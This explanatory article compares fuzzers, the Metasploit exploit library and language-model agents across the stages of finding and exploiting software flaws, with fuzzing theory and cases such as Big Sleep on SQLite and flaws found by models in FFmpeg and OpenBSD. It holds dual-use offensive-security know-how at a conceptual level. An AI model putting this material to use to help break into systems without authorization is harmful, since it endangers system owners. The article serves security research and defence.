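# Language models, fuzzers and exploit libraries in offensive cybersecurity: how they compare

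## What fuzzers, exploit libraries and language models each do

Offensive cybersecurity is the work of finding mistakes in software and using them to get into computers. Criminals and intelligence services do it, and so do penetration testers, whom a system's owner hires to attack it and report the results. People have automated parts of the work for decades. Fuzzers, which run a program on many generated inputs and watch for failures, date from the late 1980s. Exploit libraries store finished attacks on known flaws, and the best-known one, Metasploit, appeared in 2003. Since 2023, security researchers have also used large language models, neural networks trained on huge collections of text to interpret and write ordinary language and code.

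All of these tools are dual-use, meaning they are useful for both defending and attacking systems. The danger language models add depends on their uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a tool than without it. The sensible baseline is what an attacker could already do with a fuzzer and a copy of Metasploit, both of which are free.

### From a mistake to a break-in

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that someone could use to make the software do something its owner does not allow. Some flaws are slips in a single line, while others appear only when a program gets into a rare combination of states. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out that no algorithm can rule out flaws of this second kind for programs in general. Once a flaw is public, it usually has a CVE, a shared identifier. A zero-day is a flaw that the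 software's maintainers do not yet know about. An n-day is a public flaw for which some owners have not installed the patch, so an attacker who is content with n-days does not need to discover new flaws.

Going from the mistake to the break-in takes four stages.

1. Finding: someone, or some tool, locates code that seems to contain a flaw.
2. Confirming: a proof of concept, an input or short program that often does no more than crash the software, shows that the flaw is real. A reported flaw that is not real is a false positive.
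3. Building the exploit: an exploit is a program or input that uses the vulnerability to gain something, such as control of a machine.
4. Attacking a target: the attacker works out what software a particular machine runs, gets the exploit to succeed there, and then runs a payload, the code that does what the attacker came for. This may also take privilege escalation, which means going from an ordinary user's rights on the machine to full control of it.

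Turning a proof of concept into an exploit takes much more work for some flaws than for others. CSET explains that the exploit for a simple flaw in a web application may be a few lines long. For a memory error in a C or C++ program, a proof of concept may only crash the program. To take control of it, the exploit writer often has to arrange the contents of the target's memory beforehand, get past protections that don't appear in the flawed code, and leave the program running afterwards.

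Defenders follow much of the same sequence. A maintainer needs the proof of concept to reproduce the problem and may want an exploit to test the patch, although CSET warns that a failed exploit does not prove that the software is safe.

The tools cover different stretches of this route:

| Stage | Fuzzer | Metasploit | Agent driven by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Yes, if the flaw causes a failure the fuzzer can detect | No; it starts from flaws already known | Yes |
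| Confirming it | Yes; it saves the input that caused the failure | Only whether a given target has a known flaw | Yes |
| Building the exploit | No | Stores exploits that people have written | Yes |
| Attacking a target | No | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" in the last column means that researchers have built agents for the stage. How well those agents do is a separate matter.

As the table shows, the three do different jobs, so ranking them overall would be misleading. Fuzzers produce crashes but don't break into systems, and Metasploit doesn't help with undiscovered flaws. Language model agents are best compared one stage at a time: with fuzzers at finding and confirming flaws, with Metasploit at attacking targets with known flaws, and with human experts at building new exploits.

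### Fuzzing, from line noise to OSS-Fuzz

Programmers fed random punched cards to their programs in the 1950s, but the name "fuzz" and the systematic practice come from the University of Wisconsin-Madison. One stormy night in autumn 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist there, dialled in to his office computer from home. Noise on the telephone line added stray characters to what he typed. Such noise was normal at the time, but he was surprised that it crashed the programs reading his input. Miller offered the problem to his graduate class as a project. Three teams attempted it and only one succeeded, according to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter he co-wrote.

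That team's report, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989), describes a program that produced random characters and sent them to 88 of the standard utilities of the Unix operating system. The team used a very crude oracle, the term for whatever decides automatically that a failure has occurred. A program failed if it crashed or hung, and otherwise it passed, even if its output was wrong. Because nobody had to write down the correct output of each program, the same test worked on all of them.

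The first journal to receive the paper rejected it, and one reviewer suggested that Miller consider leaving computer science. *Communications of the ACM* published it in December 1990. The work was connected with security from the start, because Miller and colleagues traced one crash to the same programming habit that had given the 1988 Internet worm one of its ways into other machines.

Most programs check the format of their input first and reject nonsense, so purely random input rarely reaches the code behind the check. Measuring coverage, the parts of a program's code that an input causes to run, made fuzzing a standard security tool. In 2007 the security researcher Tavis Ormandy used coverage to pick the most useful inputs out of a large collection, then used those as the starting point for fuzzing. In AFL++'s *Historical Notes*, Michał Zalewski names this work as his chief inspiration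 for American fuzzy lop (AFL), the fuzzer he released in November 2013. AFL alters existing inputs at random and keeps the ones that reach new code. It needed almost no configuration, which probably contributed as much to its popularity as the algorithm did. Zalewski no longer updates AFL, and its home page directs visitors to AFL++, a version that other developers maintain.

Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) introduced a service that continuously fuzzes important open-source projects on Google's machines. It paired a coverage-guided fuzzer with a sanitizer, which stops the program when it misuses memory, even if the program would not otherwise have crashed. This gave the fuzzer a more sensitive oracle than Miller's. At launch, the service ran about four trillion test inputs a week.

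An early case shows how OSS-Fuzz works. A change to FreeType, a library that displays text on more than a billion devices, introduced a memory error. Within a day, the fuzzer found the error, OSS-Fuzz notified the maintainer, the maintainer fixed it, and OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix. The fuzzer had taken only hours to find the error, and the maintainer could fix it without anyone building an exploit.

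By 2016, fuzzers had also become components of larger systems. In August that year DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which fully automatic systems competed for 11 hours to find, exploit and repair flaws. Automated exploit building is therefore older than today's language models, at least under contest conditions.

### Metasploit, from 11 exploits to a standard library

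In 2003 H. D. Moore was a penetration tester at a small security firm. His team depended on a disorganized collection of scripts and borrowed exploits, and management had no time to organize them. In *Metasploit and Money*, Moore (2010) recounts that he began organizing them for fun and at first designed the project as a game in which the target network was the map and the exploits were the weapons.

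Exploit libraries address problems that Moore found in the exploits then in circulation, which had usually been written to work once, on one test machine. They had fixed memory addresses, outdated built-in payloads and no documentation of the flaw's limits, so a professional who needed the exploit on a slightly different system had to work out the flaw all over again. Metasploit separated the exploit from the payload. An exploit module is a packaged, reusable exploit for one known flaw, which the user can combine with any suitable payload and run without understanding the flaw. That convenience is also the root of the dual-use complaint about Metasploit, and Moore remembers experienced exploit writers dismissing version 2.0 as a toy for "script kiddies", attackers who run tools they could not have written.

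Metasploit 1.0 came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits. By version 3.0, in March 2007, the developers had rewritten the whole framework in another programming language and it had 177 exploits, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit Hits 1000 Exploits* (2012). Rapid7, a security company, bought the project in October 2009 and assigned paid staff to it while keeping the code open. The library reached 1,000 exploits in December 2012. It also holds auxiliary modules, for tasks such as scanning a network, and post-exploitation modules, for use once an attacker is inside. Counting all of these, it had about 1,700 modules at the end of 2012 and has about 4,500 now, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 6.5 Released* (2026).

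Contributors added about four exploits a week in 2011 and 2012. Over the two years before July 2026 they added 422 modules of every kind, again about four a week. An exploit library grows as fast as people write modules for it and its maintainers accept them, and that rate does not seem to have risen much in more than a decade.

### Language models, from assistants to agents

Language models have a much shorter history in this field than fuzzers or exploit libraries. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers 100 peer-reviewed papers, none from before January 2023, because sufficiently capable models appeared only at the end of 2022.

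The early language-model systems were mostly assistants. PentestGPT, from 2023, used a model to break a penetration test into smaller tasks and reason about each, while a person steered. *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) compares it with three other systems from 2023 and 2024 and rates none of the four as fully automated. These ratings call for some caution, because the only language-model system rated fully automated is the paper's own, and the paper also mentions agents by Fang and colleagues that had already attacked websites and n-days without help. Still, systems have gradually stopped needing a person to copy commands back and forth.

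The agent replaced that person. It is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and reading their results before it decides on the next step. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, divides the work and checks the results. Nie and colleagues complain that researchers use "agent" loosely, for anything from one model with a few tools to a team of models that plan, act and criticise one another. The loose usage matters because two groups can use the same model in different scaffolds and get quite different results, and a reader who sees only the model's name will attribute all of the difference to the model.

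The tasks in their survey include detecting vulnerabilities, developing exploits and penetration testing, which together cover all four stages. The survey lists fuzzers and penetration-testing frameworks among the tools that agents call. *APT-Agent*, for example, is an agent that selects modules from the Metasploit penetration-testing framework. The makers of the older tools have begun to support this use. The July 2026 release of Metasploit includes an official server that lets AI applications query the library, although the actions that run modules are off by default.

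A system that can write its own attack code still has reasons to use a fuzzer from the 2010s. A model costs money for every word it reads or writes, while a fuzzer can try an input in a fraction of a second for almost nothing. A sanitizer's results also don't depend on the model's assessment of its own work. Where Metasploit has a suitable module, somebody has already built the exploit.

The older tools also benefit from language models. Fuzzers have always needed an expert to set them up, especially to write the test driver, the small program that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. CSET describes agents that write test drivers, prepare starting inputs, run the fuzzer, interpret the crashes and propose repairs.

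This mixing makes the comparison even harder. If an agent writes a test driver and a fuzzer then uses it to find a flaw, both contributed, and a tally that credits only the model overstates what the model did. CSET notes that a fuzzer under an AI's control still finds only the kinds of flaw that fuzzers find. It will miss, for example, a mistake in a business application's rules that appears only when the application interacts with other systems. An agent can also look for such a mistake without the fuzzer, by reading the source code.

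### What to ask of each tool

One difference between the tools is how they choose what to try next. A fuzzer makes random changes to its inputs and uses code coverage to choose which changes to build on. Metasploit mostly leaves the choice to its user, who can search the library by name, platform or CVE, among other criteria, as Rapid7's *Modules* explains. In a language model agent, the model chooses based on what it has read so far, which can include the code, its documentation and the error message from the last attempt.

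The other question is how often each tool's output works, which means something different for each tool. A fuzzer delivers an input that makes a program fail. Anyone can confirm the failure by running the input again, but it may be useless to an attacker. A Metasploit exploit module should give access to a machine, and each one has a rank for how reliably its developers expect it to do so. An agent may deliver anything from a paragraph describing a suspected flaw to control of a server. If it delivers only the paragraph, without a proof of concept, a maintainer may have to spend hours in the code before finding out that it was a false positive.

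## Theory: how fuzzers search and why their finds slow down

A coverage-guided fuzzer has no information about what the program under test is for. It starts from a few sample inputs, called seeds, and repeats a short loop, often hundreds or thousands of times a second:

1. Pick one of the stored inputs.
2. Change it at random, for instance by flipping a bit or deleting a few bytes.
3. Run the program on the result and record which parts of the code ran.
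4. If the input reached new code, store it for later rounds.
5. If the oracle fires, save the input and report the failure.

The most common fuzzers record coverage as edges, as GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains. An edge is a step from one block of code to the next, and the fuzzer keeps a table of the edges each input has taken. The fourth step lets the fuzzer work deeper into the program, because an input that gets past one check becomes the starting point for attempts on the next.

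### What a sanitizer's report is worth

Sanitizers add checks to the program. A memory-error sanitizer checks whether the program is about to read or write memory outside the area it should be using. When a check fails, the error really occurred, and the fuzzer has saved the input that caused it. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, credit OSS-Fuzz with a "near-zero false positive rate". This is Google describing its own service, but the claim is plausible given how sanitizers work. False positives come mainly from badly written test drivers that call a function in a way no real program would.

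A real fault may still be useless to an attacker, and many reports are duplicates. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) counted the reports that Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, filed about V8, the engine in Google's Chrome browser. It filed 316 from April to September 2026, of which 178 were labelled "vulnerability". After Groß removed duplicates, reports of intended behaviour and reports that no code fix mentioned, 37 vulnerabilities remained. In one typical case, the system probably filed the same bug twice because the two crashes left slightly different traces, and the second report closed automatically when an engineer fixed the first.

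Some oracles are less dependable than a memory check. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) identifies three troublesome kinds of report: failures that don't recur reliably, timeouts and out-of-memory errors. Timeouts are often false alarms, according to GitHub, but a few expose inputs that an attacker could use to stall a service.

### A 32-bit check, with and without feedback

Suppose a program runs some code only if four bytes of its input match one exact value. Four bytes have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so random guessing takes that many tries on average. At 10,000 runs a second, that is about five days.

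Now suppose the program checks the bytes one at a time, with a separate branch for each. A random guess gets the first byte right once in 256 tries. When it does, the program takes a new edge, so the fuzzer stores the input and goes on to the second byte. All four bytes take about 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, or a tenth of a second. Feedback has replaced 256 × 256 × 256 × 256 with 256 + 256 + 256 + 256. (Both calculations assume that the fuzzer changes only the bytes that matter. A real one also has to hit the right place in the file.)

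However, many programs compare all four bytes in a single operation. This creates only one branch, so a guess with three correct bytes looks no better than a guess with none, and the fuzzer again needs 4.3 billion tries. One remedy, available in AFL++, is to record the values that the program compares and copy the expected value into the input.

Symbolic execution is a more general remedy. It treats the input as unknowns, collects the conditions along a path through the program and uses a constraint solver to look for values that satisfy all of them. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Cadar (2020) call fuzzing based on this technique "white-box". A solver can find a value that passes the 32-bit check almost at once, but analysing a path takes much longer than running a random input. Marcel Böhme and Soumya Paul argued in an earlier analysis that even the most effective technique is less efficient than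 random testing if it spends too long on each input.

### Estimating what the fuzzer has not found

Even with good feedback, discoveries slow down. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from fuzzing runs, describes coverage that rises steeply and then flattens, with the easy branches covered well within 72 hours. The person running the fuzzer then has to decide whether to continue, and how much confidence to take from days without a crash.

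*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method from ecology to fuzzing. Ecologists who catch insects in a rain forest can estimate from the catch how many species they have missed. *STADS* treats each input as an insect, whose species is the path it takes through the program, together with whether it crashes. Most of the information about the missing species comes from the rare ones, so the method counts singletons, the paths that exactly one input has taken.

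The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input finds something new is

U ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of singletons and n is the number of inputs so far. To see why, take one input out of the record at random. It was a discovery, compared with all the others, only if no other input took its path. The chance of picking such an input is f₁ / n, and the next input is in nearly the same position as the one removed.

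Böhme ran AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Singletons | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in ten million |
| Expected wait for a new path | About 1.5 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

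After a week and 973 million inputs, AFL had found 5,392 paths and no crashes. The last six days added only about two percentage points of path coverage.

If no input has crashed so far, U is also an upper limit on the chance that the next one will, because a first crash would be a new species. A fuzzing run that finds no crashes is therefore some evidence that crashes are unlikely. But the limit applies to a single input, and a fuzzer runs many millions a day. It also covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its seeds, and only failures that the oracle detects.

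A fuzzer, unlike an ecologist, also makes new inputs from the ones it has found, so its odds of reaching new code change during the run. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, Böhme's method predicted that AFL would have covered 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later. AFL had covered 83.3% by then, because it had suddenly reached new code. Early estimates of the total number of reachable paths can also be wrong. The 12-hour figures imply about 6,400, whereas the estimate after a week was 5,408. Across six programs and 8.2 months of fuzzing, Böhme found that such errors shrank as the runs grew longer.

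### Why each new flaw costs more

When discoveries slow down, adding machines helps find the same flaws faster. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that twice the machines take half the time. In their data, 512 machines needed less than a minute to expose flaws that took one machine 5 hours and 40 minutes. But they found that a steady increase in the number of flaws discovered in the same time requires an exponential increase in machines, so each further flaw might require doubling the number of machines again.

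If a flaw turns up with probability p on each input, the chance of having found it after n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance stays close to zero while n is far below 1/p, reaches about 63% when n equals 1/p, and is close to 100% soon afterwards. Finding a flaw therefore takes roughly 1/p inputs.

Suppose a program has 11 flaws, and the easiest takes a fuzzer about one million inputs to find, the next two million, the next four million and so on. Each doubling of the number of inputs then finds about one more flaw, and the last flaw takes 1,024 times as many inputs as the first. Real programs seem to be similar, with a few flaws that are easy to trigger and a great many that inputs very rarely trigger.

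Böhme and Falk drew their result from more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs, using AFL and another popular fuzzer, LibFuzzer. It rests on several assumptions:

- The fuzzer stays the same. A better one changes the price of each flaw.
- Rarity follows a power law, roughly the pattern in the example above. The result fails if all the remaining flaws are equally rare or if only one is left.
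- Machines share their stored inputs instantly and at no cost. This makes the result optimistic. In a small test, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share inputs did little better than 32 fuzzers with no coverage feedback at all.
- Speeding up a recording is a fair substitute for adding machines. The researchers did not run thousands of machines together. They took recorded runs and divided the times, so that a one-hour run on one machine stood for a half-hour run on two.

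The evidence is better for coverage than for vulnerabilities, because a program has thousands of branches to count, while the direct count of vulnerabilities comes from 25 programs with a known flaw in each. Results also varied between programs. On three of the six programs that the researchers fuzzed with AFL, increasing the number of machines exponentially produced a less than linear increase in stored inputs. On libxml2, a library for reading XML files, coverage grew slowly at first and then suddenly jumped.

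If the result holds, it helps whoever fuzzes first. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million for a month, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would then find at most five more. But in software that nobody has fuzzed, anyone with a laptop can still find the flaws that are easy to find. New code can also introduce easy-to-find flaws, which is one reason to keep fuzzing a program like V8 after years of work on it.

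OSS-Fuzz shows some of this pattern. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) examined about 1.12 million of its sessions in 878 projects. Many bugs were already in the code when a project joined, so the service found bugs at a high rate early on. Coverage kept rising after that, and the changes in coverage helped expose more bugs.

By May 2025, the OSS-Fuzz service had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to the latest totals in Google's *OSS-Fuzz*. *Raise or Check?* (2026) reports that the service was fuzzing 1,320 projects by that August. In 2017, Chang, Arya and colleagues had reported just over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects in *OSS-Fuzz*.

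*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* counted 23,907 bugs in 316 projects in 2021, about 76 per project. The 2025 totals work out to about 50 per project. The two counts may use different definitions, and newer projects have had less time to accumulate bugs. Still, OSS-Fuzz's bug total seems to have grown largely because more projects joined.

### What fuzzers miss, and what helps

For some flaws p is zero, or so small that no realistic number of machines would help. The simplest case is a flaw in code that no test driver calls. GStreamer, which plays media files on many Linux desktops, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. It had two active test drivers, compared with 139 for the encryption library OpenSSL, and those two covered about 19% of GStreamer's code.

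A project can also look well tested while depending on poorly tested code. The PDF library Poppler had 16 test drivers and about 60% coverage. Evince, a document viewer that uses Poppler, also shipped with the library DjVuLibre, which was missing from the OSS-Fuzz build. The same researcher found a critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre. GitHub also warns that maintainers may assume their project is safe once it has joined OSS-Fuzz, even if it no longer builds and the service is not fuzzing it.

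Language models can write some of the missing test drivers. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reports that one such driver exposed CVE-2024-9143, a now-patched OpenSSL flaw that had probably existed for two decades. Google believes the existing human-written drivers could not have found it. The Hacker News (2024) reported that model-written drivers had by then extended coverage by over 370,000 lines of code across 272 C and C++ projects.

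A fuzzer can run a faulty line and still miss the flaw if it appears only for certain values. In an example from GitHub, a fuzzer runs one function of an invented web server 1,910 times without a failure, although the function divides by zero when one field is exactly 4,312. In real software, fuzzers ran a faulty line in the media library FFmpeg more than five million times without exposing the flaw. A tester can make the fuzzer treat different ranges of a variable as if they were different code, which rewards it for trying new values. Doing this for every variable would overwhelm the fuzzer, so someone has to choose the important ones.

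Input size and running time also limit what fuzzers can find. AFL caps inputs at about one megabyte because large inputs slow everything down, but one flaw in libxml2, CVE-2022-40303, needs an input of more than two gigabytes to trigger it. Fuzzers also typically allow each run only a few milliseconds, whereas a proof of concept for one Poppler flaw took 12 hours to finish. GitHub knows of no effective fuzzing strategy for such cases and recommends static analysis, symbolic execution or manual review.

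Highly structured inputs are hard for a different reason. Almost any random change to a message in JSON, a common data format, makes it fail the program's format check. A grammar, a set of rules for building valid inputs, gets the fuzzer past that check. Fuzzilli takes a similar approach to generating JavaScript programs, and GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets* describes a generator of MP4 video files built to look for flaws in GStreamer.

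Such generators take a lot of manual work. Team Atlanta, which won a DARPA contest, gives an example in *MLLA*, its account of a bug-finding system. If a generator for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, gets one detail of the opening messages wrong, the fuzzer gets no further than the parser, which checks the format.

When a grammar or a better kind of feedback works, it can speed up the search far more than extra hardware. In the 32-bit example, confirming one byte at a time cut the work by a factor of about four million, and matching that by brute force would take about four million times as many machines.

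Some flaws depend on the order of events. Edge coverage records which steps a program took but not their sequence. If a program passes data through several plug-ins that change shared settings, two different orders can leave it in different states but produce the same coverage, so the fuzzer discards the second input. AFL++ can also record some of the preceding steps, but this makes the space it has to cover much larger. Snapshot fuzzing saves the program in an interesting state and returns to it before each test, so the fuzzer doesn't have to repeat the whole sequence. Flaws that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations remain hard to find by fuzzing, according to Groß and Smith in a talk on Fuzzilli.

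The last blind spot is logic errors that cause no crash. If a web shop shows one customer another customer's orders, a memory sanitizer detects nothing wrong. Logic errors matter even when attackers are after memory corruption. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) cites the V8 team's finding that the engine's vulnerabilities are rarely memory errors to begin with, and are mostly logic errors that an attacker can turn into memory corruption.

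Old bugs give a fuzzer limited help here. Park and Yun describe two V8 flaws, CVE-2025-10892 and CVE-2026-2649, with much the same cause. JavaScript triggers one, and WebAssembly, another language that browsers run, triggers the other. A fuzzer that makes random changes to the JavaScript proof of concept stays close to the original code and is very unlikely to reach the WebAssembly flaw.

Grammars and symbolic execution help fuzzers reach more code, but they don't supply the missing oracle. Testers can sometimes build one for a particular rule, for instance by running the same script with and without the engine's optimizations and reporting any difference in the result. For the web shop, somebody would first have to write down which customers may see which orders, in a form a program can check.

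## Design and theory: how language models search code

Someone who reads the web shop's code can usually guess the missing rule. If every other page checks who is logged in before it shows an order, the one page that doesn't is probably missing the check by mistake. Language models can make the same kind of guess, so unlike a fuzzer, they can start their search from what the code seems meant to do.

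### Hypothesis and test

Several teams have published designs for such a search, and the designs are much alike. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how the AI company Anthropic searched open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected partners. The search had five steps:

1. Rank. The model scored each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that processes raw data from the internet gets a 5.
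2. Read. Separate agents each took a different file, starting with the highest scores, and read the code.
3. Form a hypothesis. The agent looked for something that might go wrong and for an input that might cause it.
4. Test. The agent ran the program, sometimes with a debugger, and kept, changed or dropped the hypothesis. It went back to reading as often as necessary, and finished with either a proof of concept or a statement that it had found nothing.
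5. Judge. Another copy of the model received the report and decided whether the flaw was real and whether it mattered. This removed flaws that were technically valid but would affect hardly anyone.

For almost all of the flaws, people did nothing between the first request and the finished report.

*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) replaces the first step with ordinary program analysis, which discards every function that outside input can't reach. In OpenSSL, this left 390 of 15,232 functions, which a model then narrowed to 49 for close reading. The filter saves a lot of money, but if it wrongly discards a function, no model will look for a flaw there.

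The loop resembles a fuzzer's, with different contents:

| | Coverage-guided fuzzer | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|
| What guides the next try | Whether the last input reached new code | What the agent has read, and how the last test went |
| Cost of one try | A fraction of a second of processor time | Under $20 per run, on average, in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD |
| What counts as success | The oracle fires | A report that survives checking, preferably with a proof of concept |

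Each try costs far less with a fuzzer than with an agent. If a processor costs four cents an hour and runs 1,000 inputs a second, $20 pays for 1.8 billion tries. An agent may test several hypotheses in one run, but it still makes very few tries for the same money, so its guesses have to be far better than random ones.

### Variants of old flaws

A language model can make better guesses if it starts from a flaw that somebody has already fixed. Programmers often make the same mistake in several places and fix only the one they know about. Project Zero (2024), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, observed that attackers kept exploiting these variants, evidently because looking for them by hand was worth the effort. The team also thought language models were better suited to this task than to an open-ended search, because the old flaw gives them a concrete theory to start from.

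The team and Google DeepMind built an agent called Big Sleep and tried it on SQLite, a widely used database engine. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones, and asked the agent to look for related problems that each change had left behind. One run found a memory error that an attacker could probably have exploited. The maintainers fixed it the day they received the report, before the error reached an official release.

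In that run, the agent started with a vague idea about how SQLite handled certain queries. Its first test failed because a component was missing, so it switched to another component and triggered a slightly different bug, only loosely related to the change it had started from. Its explanation became precise only after the program crashed. Project Zero says that human researchers often work this way too. An agent's hypothesis can evidently be useful even if it isn't right, as long as the agent can run the program and see what happens.

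Fuzzers had missed the error partly because OSS-Fuzz's test driver left out the component that contained it. The researchers then ran AFL for 150 processor-hours on a version that included the component, with the relevant keywords among the starting inputs, and still didn't find the error. Code coverage seemed to be a poor guide to finding it. The trial was small, and AFL is badly suited to highly structured inputs such as database queries. The researchers thought that a fuzzer built for SQLite would probably do at least as well as their agent.

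That judgment dates from 2024 and concerned an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro. In July 2025 Google Cloud reported that Big Sleep, combined with Google's threat intelligence, had found another SQLite flaw, one that only attackers had known about. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how variant search has since become routine. Big Sleep checks changes to Chrome every 24 hours, and the Chrome team's own search agent can consult all the browser's past CVEs and its entire change history.

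An agent can also turn to old fixes without being told to. In February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described using Claude Opus 4.6 to search GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. The agent tried fuzzing and then reading the code, and neither worked. It then went through the project's change history, found a security fix, and looked for other places that used the same function. One of them lacked the fix. A fuzzer couldn't have searched this way, because the change history isn't part of the program it runs.

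### Two flaws that mutation rarely reaches

Two patched flaws from Anthropic's April 2026 report show what reading code can add to automated testing. The first is in FFmpeg, the media library. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

In the H.264 video format, each frame consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg numbers the slices with a counter that can go into the billions, but it records the numbers in a table whose entries can't exceed 65,535. The table also uses 65,535 to mean "no slice here". Real video has only a few slices per frame, so the slice numbers never reach 65,535. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice has that number. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes outside the memory it should be using. The weakness dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability.

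A fuzzer could in principle add slices one at a time, but edge coverage would show no progress because slice 40,000 runs the same code as slice 400. The one-byte-at-a-time check in the previous section gave the fuzzer feedback after each correct byte, but here it would have to take some 65,000 steps without any. Every slice must also pass the decoder's validity checks, and AFL's one-megabyte cap on inputs would leave only 16 bytes per slice.

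A reader has a shorter route. An independent researcher, tosanjay (2026), in *Detecting a 21-Year-Old FFmpeg Vulnerability Using LLM-Augmented Datalog Analysis*, examined a version in which the declarations of the slice number and the table are two lines apart. Anyone who notices that one can hold larger numbers than the other can ask what happens when the count gets too high, and a short program can generate 65,536 slices as easily as ten. (Tosanjay's own tool flagged the flaw too, but only after Anthropic had published it and with instructions to look for this kind of mismatch.)

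The flaw was visible in the code, but people had been reading that code for 16 years without noticing it. The model's advantage may be largely that it is cheap enough to have it read every important file closely, including those a human expert would assume somebody else had checked. The flaw was not among the worst the search found. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical and think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

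The second flaw had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Network packets with certain invalid options could crash the kernel, the core of the system (OpenBSD, 2026). The options belong to TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, and let a receiver report which stretches of data have arrived when others are missing. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported stretch but not its start.

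That omission was harmless in ordinary use. It mattered only because of a second mistake, in code that could run only if the start was below one number and also above a larger one. Normally no number could meet both conditions, but TCP's numbers wrap around when they reach their maximum, like a car's odometer, and OpenBSD's way of comparing them gives wrong results when two numbers are extremely far apart. A suitable start could therefore pass both checks and crash the kernel.

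Plura points out in *OpenBSD 7.9* that a fuzz test would have had to produce a start at a very unusual distance from the real gap in the data while the connection was in the right state. A fuzzer gets no signal from meeting only some of these conditions, because the missing check has no visible effect by itself. An agent that reads the code can notice the missing check first and then work out which other conditions would make it matter.

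OpenBSD released the three-line repair on 25 March 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, and classed it as a reliability fix. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine but not control it, and Plura doubts that anyone ever exploited it.

Anthropic picked both flaws as particularly interesting, so they aren't evidence of how often reading code succeeds where mutation fails, but they do show why more hours of the same fuzzing might never have found them. The February work with Opus 4.6 includes a third case, a flaw in CGIF, a library for GIF images. CGIF was written on the assumption that compressing data never makes it larger, which is nearly always true. The assumption fails only after a particular sequence of operations fills up a table that the compression method uses. According to Carlini and colleagues, tests that ran every line and took every branch could still have missed the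 flaw. To find it, the agent needed to understand the compression method, which it could have learned from sources other than CGIF's code.

### How much repetition helps

A model can give different answers to the same question, so a second run may find a flaw that the first one missed. If runs are independent and each finds a given flaw with probability p, then n runs find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the previous section. Here n is in the tens or hundreds rather than the millions.

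Some of the best public numbers for p come from 2025. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 on a flaw he had already found by hand in ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of code and told it what type of memory error to look for, but it could not use tools or run anything. In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, reported no flaw 66 times and made 28 false reports. These counts total 102, so either one of them is slightly off or some runs produced more than one report.

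With p = 0.08, the chance of missing the flaw 36 times in a row is 0.92³⁶, or about 5%, so 36 runs give a 95% chance of finding it. They would also produce about ten false reports. Heelan tried the same code on Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older Anthropic model, and then gave o3 a larger extract of about 12,000 lines:

| Model and amount of code | Found the known flaw | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
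| o3, 3,300 lines | 8 in 100 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines | 3 in 100 | 99 |
| o3, 12,000 lines | 1 in 100 | 299 |

A run on the larger extract also used almost four times as much input. Reaching 95% would take about 1 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) with the small extract and about 30 million with the large one, which is a good reason to give each agent a single file. But the larger extract covered more code, and o3 reported a similar flaw there that Heelan hadn't known about, the one named in his title.

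These models are old now, and the figures are rough even for them. Eight successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%, which would mean 74 runs at the lower rate and 19 at the higher.

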